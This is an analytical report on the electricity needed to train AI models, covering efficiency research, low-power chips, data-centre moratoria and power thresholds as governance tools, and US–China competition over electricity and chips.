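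As Byrnes points out, the size of the genome limits how much evolution can have contributed directly. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, while the weights of the model in the ten-gigawatt example take up about 140 terabytes. Evolution therefore can't have passed on anything like a trained model, though it could have passed on a wiring plan, some instincts and a very good rule for learning.

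However, even a short recipe can take a huge amount of computation to find. A search doesn't have to be repeated once it has succeeded, so most of evolution's computation is better compared with research than with a training run. This doesn't undermine Byrnes's claim about how much computation a run would need, but it makes it harder to believe that someone will find the method soon.

### One run for many users

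Comparing a training run with one person also ignores how many people use the result. A developer can train a model once and copy it, whereas schools have to teach every child separately. If the ten-gigawatt run produced a model that did the work of 4.6 million people, the run would have used no more energy per worker than a brain does in 30 years. ChatGPT has about a billion weekly users, according to Ostrovsky. The run's 24 terawatt-hours divided among that many people is 24 kilowatt-hours each, less than an average US home uses in a day. The brains of all eight billion people draw about 160 gigawatts, 16 times as much power as the run.

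A model also learns far more than a person does. Someone who read three or four words a second, 16 hours a day, for 30 years would read about 2 billion words. The model in the ten-gigawatt example trains on 2,000 trillion tokens, roughly a million times as many. Some of the extra energy therefore goes into breadth, such as knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of programming languages. It is unclear how much, because nobody knows how to train a model that has a person's ability but only a person's breadth of knowledge.

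All this helps explain why a company would consider such a run worth the electricity. It doesn't make ten gigawatts easier to obtain, and it isn't evidence that learning has to use so much power.

### No such method yet

The most practical objection is that nobody has found the method, despite decades of research and billions of dollars in spending. Byrnes himself writes that there are dozens of competing theories about the layers of the cortex, and that the simulations built on them are toys with no modern practical use. In AI, researchers have designed several alternatives to the Transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM. These have roughly matched it in many tests, but none has been shown to need only a thousandth of the computation. Because they use the same general approach to training, they provide little evidence about a method that works differently.

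Byrnes replies that valuable ideas sometimes go unnoticed for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. He concedes that this is rare for technologies with so much profit at stake. His examples show that a sudden breakthrough is possible, but that isn't enough to base power supply plans on. Cotra also expected researchers to find other routes eventually. She thought her model underestimated the chance of transformative AI in the long run because it covered only larger versions of 2020 methods.

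Researchers at Graz University of Technology in Austria and Italy's National Research Council have built a planning system modelled on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. It stores a map of how things are related, generates possible futures at random and builds plans from reusable parts. It found routes in two dimensions, located itself in abstract spaces with more dimensions, and assembled and took apart structures made of blocks. 刘 (2026), in *新AI模型将人脑高效工作逻辑提炼成算法*, reports that it used far less energy than large language models and could adapt to changes without new training. The team sees it as most useful in robots and self-driving cars, and does not intend it to replace large language models. Since those models can do far more than these three tasks, the difference in energy is weak evidence of how much energy it would take to train a general system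 this way.

### Low-power hardware

Other groups want to change the chips. Ordinary chips use much of their energy moving numbers between memory and the circuits that multiply them. The brain keeps its long-term memory where it does its computing, and neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement. Their artificial neurons typically use energy only when they send a signal. Analogue chips represent numbers as physical quantities such as voltages or currents. Two currents that meet on a wire add together, which saves the energy a digital circuit would use to add them.

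The reported savings are large, but they come from narrow tasks:

- In July 2026, engineers at a start-up said that their image generator, which uses oscillators, could be 1,000 times as energy-efficient as existing ones, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient*.
- A chip modelled on the brain's control of fast movements solved problems with 10,000 times fewer calculations, as reported in Live Science's *New AI chip mimics the human brain's capacity for split-second motor control*.
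- Flourish, a start-up that studies real neurons in order to copy them, promises AI that runs on a laptop's worth of power. It has raised $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (2026).

None of these is a measurement of the energy needed to train a large language model. The oscillator figure is for generating images with an already trained model. Counting calculations doesn't measure energy either, because moving data can use far more energy than the arithmetic. Flourish's funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the idea works.

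Training is also harder than inference for analogue hardware. Analogue values pick up noise, and a finished model can often tolerate some of it. But training adjusts each weight by tiny amounts millions of times, so the noise can drown out the adjustments or build up from one step to the next.

Making AI chips more efficient cuts a data centre's power use by a smaller percentage than it cuts the chips' own, unless the rest of the data centre improves too. For every 1,000 watts that AI chips draw, the other computing equipment draws 740, and cooling and electrical losses add 700. If the AI chips needed only 1 watt and the other equipment stayed the same, cooling and losses would fall to about 300 watts. The total would drop from 2,440 watts to about 1,040, so a thousandfold improvement in the chips would cut the site's power by a factor of only 2.3. To save more, engineers would also have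 to redesign the memory and the links between chips. Live Science mentions two such attempts, one that stacks components vertically and one that sends data between components with lasers of several colours.

Price could also limit the use of low-power hardware. Chips cost so much more than power that a developer has little reason to buy an efficient chip that does less work per dollar, unless the developer can't get more electricity.

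### What developers would do with a cheaper method

Some people expect scarce power to push researchers towards methods that need less computing. Companies with few chips already have to work this way, as DeepSeek did with R1. Epoch AI describes many Chinese developers as "compute-poor" and notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in a year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

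The richest developers may soon feel similar pressure. At the end of 2025, the five with the most computing capacity probably used less than half of the world's total for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their capacity faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the total. If the two had 20% between them and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years and little left to take. After that, quadrupling their capacity every year would require worldwide investment in AI to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Without that acceleration, better methods would become the main way to keep up the pace.

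But scarcity also makes better methods harder to find. In 2024, about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went to work other than final training runs, much of it experiments to find out what works. A company short of power has to cut back on those experiments or on the final run. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from people working with toy models, who need little electricity. A shortage would speed up their work mainly by drawing money and researchers to it. Flourish's $500 million is a sign of that, but only about a thousandth of what the five largest technology companies invested in 2025.

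The rival prediction is that developers would scale up any method that needed less power. OpenAI's recent growth supports this. In both 2024 and 2025, the company tripled its power and roughly quadrupled its computing. Its chips did about a third more work per watt each year, and OpenAI used all of that gain to do more computing. It expects to have more than ten gigawatts of power in 2027.

Anthropic also plans to expand and may spend up to $567 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). At the rental price of $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, that would pay for about 10 gigawatts for five years.

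If someone found a method a thousand times as efficient, a run that takes a gigawatt today would need a megawatt. A university or a small company could train a model as good as today's best. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train a superintelligence once his hypothetical method is known. The leading developers would still have strong reason to use their gigawatt sites if the method kept producing better models with more computation. If the method ran badly on existing chips, they might have to replace the chips first, but they could keep the grid connections, transformers and cooling.

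Even a method that gained nothing from larger training runs might not reduce total demand for power. Byrnes expects there to be enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs. If each used 500 watts, 100 million of them would draw 50 gigawatts. That power would go to inference, which can be split among many smaller sites, so no developer would need ten gigawatts in one place.

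The two predictions are compatible, because one is mainly about the power needed to reach a given level of ability and the other is about the power that leading companies choose to use. Scarcity gives researchers a reason to reduce the power needed, while competition gives companies a reason to keep using more. On the evidence so far, a training method that needs less power would end the constraint for anyone content with a fixed level of ability, but power would still limit the leading companies.

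## Electricity supply as a means of governing AI development

As long as the leading AI developers want more electricity every year, anyone who can grant or refuse it has some leverage over them. In the United States, that is mostly cities, counties, states and utilities. They have begun to use this leverage, but nearly always to keep electricity bills down and protect water and air. The one major proposal to restrain AI itself by limiting data centres is a bill that Congress is unlikely to pass.

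### What makes an input governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why a government might regulate what goes into an AI model as well as how people use it. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it, and one copy runs on so few chips that nobody can reliably find every user. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a government has a better chance of stepping in before the model exists. They look for four properties in an input:

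- Detectability: outsiders can find out who has a lot of it.
- Excludability: someone can keep it from a particular user.
- Quantifiability: an inspector can measure how much a user has.
- Supply chain concentration: only a few companies produce it.

They rate computing hardware high on all four tests. They rate data and algorithms low or medium on each, partly because people can copy them at almost no cost. Their comparison does not include electricity, but the same tests apply to it.

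Large-scale electricity use is easier to detect than chips. A lorry can carry hundreds of chips unnoticed, but a gigawatt site needs a substation or a power plant, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that drew a little over 25 megawatts. The largest site now has about forty times as much IT power.

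It is hard to tell from outside what a site is computing by tracking either its electricity or its chips. A utility's meter might help distinguish training from inference, because the chips in a training run raise and lower their power draw together, while the swings from separate inference jobs should partly cancel out. But developers already use batteries and dummy calculations to smooth out training's swings and protect the grid, which would also hide the swings from anyone reading the meter.

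A developer needs electricity continuously, so a utility with legal grounds could cut off the supply halfway through a training run, whereas an export ban can't take back chips the developer has already bought. However, a developer that loses grid power can order gas engines and have power again in about two years, while the best AI chips have no such substitute.

A meter measures power more exactly than an inspector can count chips, but power is only an indirect measure of computation. A megawatt supports about 40% more computation each year as chips improve. Utilisation, the share of that computation a training run achieves, has ranged from 17% to 55%.

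Electricity's greatest weakness as a means of governing AI is that its supply chain is less concentrated than that of chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Electricity, by contrast, comes from many utilities, and anyone with land and money can install engines or solar panels. Fewer firms make this equipment, but their number is growing.

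A government can therefore use electricity to find large training sites more reliably than to stop them.

### Who controls the supply

| Lever | Who holds it in the United States | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and building permits | Cities and counties | Keep a site out of one place |
| Environmental permits | Mostly state agencies | Stop construction or an on-site gas plant |
| Grid connections | Utilities and grid operators, overseen by FERC and the states | Delay or refuse grid power |
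| Electricity tariffs | Mostly state utility commissions | Raise the cost of power |
| Leases of federal land | Federal departments | Set conditions for sites on that land |
| Bans on construction | Local governments, states or Congress | Stop all new sites of a given kind |

None of these bodies is responsible for overseeing AI. An air-quality regulator who feared that a company was about to train a dangerous model would still have to base a permit refusal on the site's emissions. A federal AI regulator would need new legislation, or the help of dozens of state and local offices, to use most of these powers.

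### New York's moratorium

On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to the state's grid, according to *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Davis Polk. In June the legislature had passed a one-year moratorium on sites of 20 megawatts or more. Hochul instead issued an executive order that applies to sites of 50 megawatts or more.

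The order requires the state's environmental agency to stop processing discretionary permits, which officials are free to refuse. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists permits for wetlands, air, water and stormwater among those it may affect. Local governments can still issue their own permits, and the state still handles routine registrations. The pause lasts until the state finishes a study of data centres' environmental effects. The governor's office expects this to take up to a year, but Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order sets no such limit.

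The study has to cover energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The order is also meant to protect other customers from higher bills. It doesn't mention AI safety, and it affects training only because it stops large new sites generally. Facilities used mainly for research are exempt. A developer might argue that training experimental models is research, but the order's examples of research, quantum computing and biomedicine, suggest a narrower meaning.

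The moratorium can have had little effect on training so far, because New York has almost no data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*). It is also fairly easy to avoid. Davis Polk suggests that clients consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts. The order counts buildings together only if they are on the same or adjoining land, so a developer could stay under the limit by building two 45-megawatt sites in different towns.

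Hochul also wants data centres to generate their own power or pay a premium for using the grid, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. That could protect households, but a developer with its own power plant would depend less on the state.

The order matters mainly as a precedent. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, report that AI advocates fear it will embolden Democrats elsewhere. Legislators in fourteen states have introduced bills to restrict new data centres, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). In early December a bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Hochul (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). The same week, Washington's governor backed tighter regulation, while environmental justice groups demanded a moratorium (Sundberg,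 2026, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*).

### Local limits and the lawsuits against them

Most of the restrictions now in force are local. On 3 November 2026, voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, approving 27 that limited or opposed the centres and rejecting 13 that would have helped them, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026).

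In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters supported a ban on data centres that need more than 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, and it sued the city nine days after the vote. It argues that it has vested rights. Under this doctrine, an owner who gets valid permits and spends heavily relying on them can finish the project under the old rules. Prologis says it has spent more than $42 million. The planning commission in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, avoided a similar dispute by judging a project under the rules in force when the developer applied, and approved it.

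Other developers have made the same argument. In North Carolina, one sued Chatham County over a 12-month moratorium that blocked a 750-megawatt project. It claimed vested rights and said it had invested $11 million (North State Journal, *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*, 2026). In August, the developers of a 100-megawatt project in Gibraltar, Michigan, sued over that city's moratorium (Allnutt, *Gibraltar faces data center developer lawsuit after city passes moratorium*, 2026).

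Opponents can also argue that a local government had no power to impose a moratorium. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid less than two months after the county board approved it. The board could then consider a $5 billion project by the company Hut 8 (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*). Threats of legal action have made it hard for counties in rural North Texas even to slow projects (Arauz Peña, 2026, *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*).

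Developers claim in federal court that data center moratoria single them out and violate their right to due process, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* also reports claims under equal protection laws. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one such suit, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it held, but the developer can sue again (Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*).

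Courts have issued too few rulings so far to tell how most of these cases will end. If they accept the vested-rights argument, moratoria will mainly affect projects that have not yet started. A large site takes about two years to build, so a local ban passed today would hardly change where companies train models before 2029.

Even a 25-megawatt limit would rule out the kind of site used to train the largest models. But the Trenton residents who opposed the project were worried about noise, water and air pollution, and would presumably have objected just as much to a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

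### A national moratorium until AI is safe

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, describes as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

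The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate, covers any site used to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. This is broader than the ban on data centres above 20 megawatts that news reports usually describe. Modern AI racks draw more than 100 kilowatts, so nearly every large AI site would meet the 20-kilowatt test, while many ordinary data centres would not. New York's order does not distinguish between AI sites and ordinary data centres.

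The bill would halt all construction and upgrading of these sites, including work already under way, until Congress passed several laws. One would require the federal government to approve AI products before their release. Others would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth, and prevent data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. The bill combines all the aims of the other measures with AI safety. This would make the moratorium hard to lift, because legislators who agreed about safety testing might still disagree for years about how to share AI companies' profits.

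The bill would affect training directly, since it covers sites used to develop models. But companies could keep using their existing sites, the largest of which has about a gigawatt of IT power. If replacing old chips with new ones doesn't count as "upgrading", the computation companies could do with the same power would keep growing by about 40% a year. If it does count, that computation would grow only through better utilisation and longer runs.

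Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, thought the moratorium bill unlikely to advance in either chamber, and Jones Day saw no widespread support for it in July. The bill is more useful as an example of how to write a power threshold aimed at AI than as a sign of future policy.

### Conditions on federal land

A government can also offer land and faster permits to developers who accept its conditions. President Biden tried this in January 2025 with an executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the defence and energy departments to look for at least three sites each that private companies could lease for a "frontier AI data center", and aimed to have the data centers operating by the end of 2027.

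The order defined such a data centre as one that could develop, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched the best of its day in performance or computation. This definition describes training much more closely than any threshold in megawatts, and it would keep up with progress because the standard rises with each new model. It would also be harder to enforce, since officials would have to judge what a site could train.

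The conditions mostly concerned energy. According to PolicyRisk's (2025) summary of the order, companies that leased a site had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's use hour by hour. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden stressed clean energy, respect for local communities and no new costs for families. The order gave less attention to AI safety, though its principles included better security at laboratories developing powerful AI and more work on evaluating the risks of future models. Its main purpose was to get large training sites built in the United States.

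President Trump revoked the order six months later, in section 4 of an order published in the Federal Register (2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the revoked order's "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The new order still uses a power threshold, but for the opposite purpose. A project with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI can qualify for faster permits, loans, grants and tax incentives, under the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

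The Biden order was in force too briefly to show whether companies would have accepted its terms. They could have built on private land instead, so the government could impose only conditions less burdensome to them than the delays they would avoid by using federal sites. The scheme rested on an executive order, so the next president could end it by issuing another.

### Tariffs and the companies' pledge

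Seven companies promised in March 2026 to pay for the power their data centres need. The American Public Power Association names the signatories as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), they will build, bring or buy new generation and pay for all grid upgrades that serve their sites. They will also negotiate separate electricity rates and pay them even if they don't use the power. Paying for unused power protects other customers if an AI company fails or builds less than it planned. TechInformed reports that the companies also agreed to make backup generators available to the grid in emergencies.

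The AI companies' ratepayer protection pledge is voluntary. Perkins Coie's *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection* describes it as an industry commitment in place of new laws. State commissions could turn much of the pledge into binding tariffs. The New York legislature's bill would create new electricity rates for data centres, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

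The pledge aims to protect household bills and does not limit training. The higher costs would not slow training much either. Chips cost about ten times as much as power, so a utility would have to charge twelve times its usual price to double the combined cost. A tariff can determine who pays for a new power line, but one that regulators could justify by the cost of supply would be too low to have much effect on how many models companies train.

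### Power as a brake or a bargaining point

The case for using electricity to slow AI rests partly on convenience. Governments can already refuse permits and grid connections, and they don't need new monitoring technology to notice a gigawatt data centre under construction. They can also act a year or more before a site trains its first model, when changing plans is still fairly cheap. Limits on data centres are also popular with voters.

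Slowing AI by controlling its electricity supply might also be better than letting a shortage slow it. Horton describes a possible future where a lack of power slows American AI "without anyone deciding it should". A shortage would slow careful and careless developers alike, whereas a government that controlled the pace could at least give power first to companies that met its safety requirements.

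Controlling when a site gets electricity gives a government far more bargaining power than controlling the price. A year without electricity costs a finished gigawatt site about $7 billion, so an authority that could connect it a year sooner could ask for outside testing of models or regular inspections in return, and the developer would still be far better off. But the authority would need spare power, and a neighbouring state could offer the same without conditions.

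The main objection is that limits on electricity are too blunt. A 100-megawatt data centre may be used to train a model, answer students' questions or process insurance claims. Final training runs take perhaps 5% of OpenAI's computing, so a limit on the company's electricity would fall mostly on its other work.

Limiting the growth of electricity supply might have little effect on the largest training run at first. If OpenAI's capacity had stopped growing at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, the power used by a 350-megawatt run containing all its final training for a year could still have grown 2.2-fold a year for about two years before it took up all of that capacity. The company would have had to give up customers and experiments, but a company racing its competitors might well do that. The shortage would then affect customers before it affected the largest training run.

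Others would be worse off too. AI services would be scarcer and more expensive for hospitals, schools and small firms. If developers responded by building gas plants, people living nearby would breathe more pollution, and utilities would have to compete with the developers for transformers.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Requests in New York total roughly 12 gigawatts, compared with 360 gigawatts of data centres in the Texas queue, although most of those will never be built. Companies often apply in several states at once, so one refusal may matter little to them. A state moratorium can protect that state's air and water, but it can't slow AI much unless most states with spare power adopt one too. A national moratorium could push sites abroad, which is why the Sanders bill would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws.

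### The leverage of investment

Companies also have bargaining power, because a state may give up a restriction to keep a single project. Earlier in 2026, Maine's legislature passed a statewide data-centre moratorium. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a proposed data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, according to an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

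The federal government mostly adds to this pressure. Trump has warned states against regulating the AI industry and criticised New York's order as harmful to the US economy. His July 2025 order offers financial support to large projects, so a state that refuses a project may also lose federal money.

New York is trying to secure public benefits from companies that want to build data centres there. According to Davis Polk, state officials have to draw up a plan for developers to pay into a fund for childcare, schools and lower energy bills. They are also considering whether to make developers pay in advance for grid improvements. Such payments could compensate people who live near the sites, but a town that relies on the money will find it harder to refuse the next expansion.

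Companies' money does not always secure local support for data centres. In November, voters rejected 13 local measures that would have helped data centres. Companies have more influence where officials decide and jobs are scarce than where residents vote on the project directly.

### How long a 20-megawatt threshold would last

A lot of training is possible under a 20-megawatt limit, even though that is only about a fiftieth of the IT power of the largest AI site. With the chips in the earlier ten-gigawatt example, a 20-megawatt site could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, roughly a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. In 400 days it could do about three-quarters of that computation. Because the limit is on power rather than energy, a developer could stay below it by training for longer.

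A developer could avoid a threshold that applied only to grid connections by using off-grid power. The 75-megawatt threshold in Texas's SB6 applies to customers who want to connect to the grid. The Sanders bill and New York's order avoid this problem by counting a site's power whatever its source. In New York, a gas plant could even make a site easier to stop, because the state can withhold the plant's air permit. Solar panels and batteries wouldn't need that permit, but their power would still count toward the threshold.

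Splitting a run across small sites is a more serious threat. A developer with 25 sites just under 20 megawatts each could do a run of almost 500 megawatts, which is within the range EPRI's forecast implies for the largest run in late 2026. Small sites are also easier to connect to the grid. Google has trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions over fairly ordinary network links, but no developer has reported spreading a run of the largest size over dozens of sites. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that this kind of training could make AI development harder to detect.

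Whether the 25 sites count as one depends on the wording of the law. New York counts buildings together only if they are on the same or adjoining land, so it would treat the sites as separate. The Sanders bill also counts sites together if they are "otherwise connected" and have a common owner or operator. If a court decided that a fibre link was a connection, the 25 sites would count as one. A developer could still rent them from 25 unrelated companies, and then only the vague phrase "at scale" would bring them under the bill.

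Falling energy use would weaken the threshold even if nobody tried to evade it. If the power needed for a given ability falls by the same factor every year, then:

> years until a run fits under the threshold = ln(power today ÷ threshold) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

At the central rate of algorithmic progress, 4.2-fold a year, a training run that needs a gigawatt today would need less than 20 megawatts in 2.7 years. The drop would take five years with Patel and Han's much lower estimate of progress, and about a year and a half with Epoch AI's high one. Grok 3 needed around 150 megawatts when xAI trained it. At the central rate, a developer could have trained an equally good model on 20 megawatts by the middle of 2026.

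Legislators could lower the threshold to keep up, but not for long. To cover models of the same ability, a 20-megawatt threshold would have to fall to 4.8 megawatts after one year, 1.1 after two and 0.27 after three. Two modern AI racks with their cooling draw more than 0.27 megawatts, so inspectors would by then have to look for training in ordinary office buildings.

The largest training runs would stay above a fixed threshold of 20 megawatts, because leading companies keep using more power. The threshold could therefore work for years if a government is mainly concerned with the most capable model in the world. It would fail much sooner if the concern is a particular ability, such as helping someone design a pathogen, because more and more groups could train a model with that ability using less than 20 megawatts.

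A threshold in FLOP would last somewhat longer, since better chips wouldn't weaken it. Better algorithms still would, threefold a year at the central estimate. But nobody can measure FLOP from outside a building. A government could find the sites by their power use and then require their owners to report how much computation they do. The United States began something similar in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters, according to Sastry and colleagues. A threshold of 20 megawatts can be rough when used this way, because the owner of a site that crosses it only has to answer questions.

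## Electricity in competition and agreements between countries

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. Many people in the AI industry expect this to help China overtake American developers. So far the extra electricity has mattered little because China lacks advanced chips to use it, while American companies have the chips but struggle to power them. The Gulf states are offering electricity and money in exchange for access to those chips. Large training sites need so much electricity that they are hard to hide, which could help countries check compliance with an agreement to limit training.

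### The argument from electricity

On average, China generates about 1,210 gigawatts and the United States about 500. In 2000, China generated a third as much as the United States, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy note in *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. China's current five-year plan aims to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union's total. Two-thirds of this new capacity should be renewable. Renewable plants produce far less than their capacity on average, but even at a fifth, the share Epoch AI uses for solar panels, they would add about 200 gigawatts, twice what Epoch AI thinks all US AI data centres would need in 2030 if demand grew aggressively.

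OpenAI has warned that the United States cannot keep its lead in AI if this "electron gap" persists. Elon Musk predicts that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, partly because of its electricity. OpenAI and Musk both build data centres and would gain from faster permits. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also suggests that electricity may be one of the biggest deciding factors.

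The best support for the argument comes from CSIS, which found that the largest American companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had, making access to more chips a secondary concern. If that is right, more power would immediately let American companies do more computing, but it wouldn't necessarily do the same for Chinese companies.

China may have more direct leverage over American AI through electrical equipment. Wen Yonggang, a data scientist at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, points out that the United States doesn't make enough transformers and imports some from China. If China banned those exports, American buyers would wait longer for transformers, regardless of how much electricity China generated.

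### Too few chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China produced 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States in 2025 and will produce 1–2% as many in 2026. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that the output of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has about a twenty-fifth of the computing capacity of Nvidia's. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

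Analysts compare different chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), about an eighth of the world's total. The estimate includes smuggled chips, legal imports and chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

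Chinese companies rent a growing share of their AI chips through foreign clouds. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they will have access to the equivalent of one million H100s this way in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These chips run on electricity from other countries' grids rather than from China's power plants.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States. In their study for Epoch AI, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, they searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

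Four buildings at Horinger have the dense cooling equipment that AI chips need, and three were operating by November 2026. Using Huawei's sales figures and assuming four months between sale and installation, analysts estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C is about 0.76 times as fast as an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's total.

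Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's IT power at 170 megawatts. The site has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, so Huawei's chips need about 2.5 times as much power for the same work. Matching Colossus 2 with Huawei chips would take about 2.4 gigawatts of IT power, which China could probably supply. It would also take about 1.5 million 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

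If all 2.8 million H100-equivalents ran in China on chips as inefficient as Horinger's, they would need about 6 gigawatts of IT power. With cooling, the total would still be less than 1% of China's average electricity generation.

### What cheap power can replace

Huawei makes up for slower chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, about five times as many as Nvidia's GB200 rack has. Each chip is a third as fast as Nvidia's, but the whole system does almost twice as much 16-bit computation, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. It draws 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for Nvidia's rack. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* calculates that Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per computation, and adds that electricity prices in the region have fallen by nearly 40% in three years.

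Using 2.3 times as much power would raise the combined cost of chips and electricity by only about 12%, because chips cost so much more than power. A Chinese developer with a good grid connection can easily accept that increase.

But making more chips uses more of what export controls have made scarce. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites an estimate that Huawei's system needs about twice as much silicon wafer and twice as much memory as Nvidia's for the same performance. Cheap power can therefore make up for inefficient chips only if a country can make or buy enough of them. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

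Chinese developers are nonetheless planning larger sites. DeepSeek wants to build a gigawatt-scale cluster from Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, according to Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Horinger's next building will use the same chip, and Epoch AI expects it to add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts. At that rate, a gigawatt of IT power would support about 270,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about four times as many and uses slightly less power.

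### When the balance could shift

China's electricity would become a large advantage if China made enough good chips at a time when American companies could no longer power theirs.

The AI Futures Project thinks China could make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly. Strict enforcement that also covers chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. Memory is the main obstacle now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chips, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's computation per gigabyte of memory should rise from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

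The United States could run short of electricity at about the time China's chips improve. If AI's electricity use keeps doubling every year, total US supply becomes a limit in the 2030s. For these two reasons, a commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. The AI Futures Project agrees that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came that late.

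If China's chips stayed as inefficient as Horinger's, China would need about 250 gigawatts to match 100 gigawatts of American AI data centres. That is a fifth of its 2025 generation and would be hard even for China to supply, so it needs more efficient chips as well as more of them.

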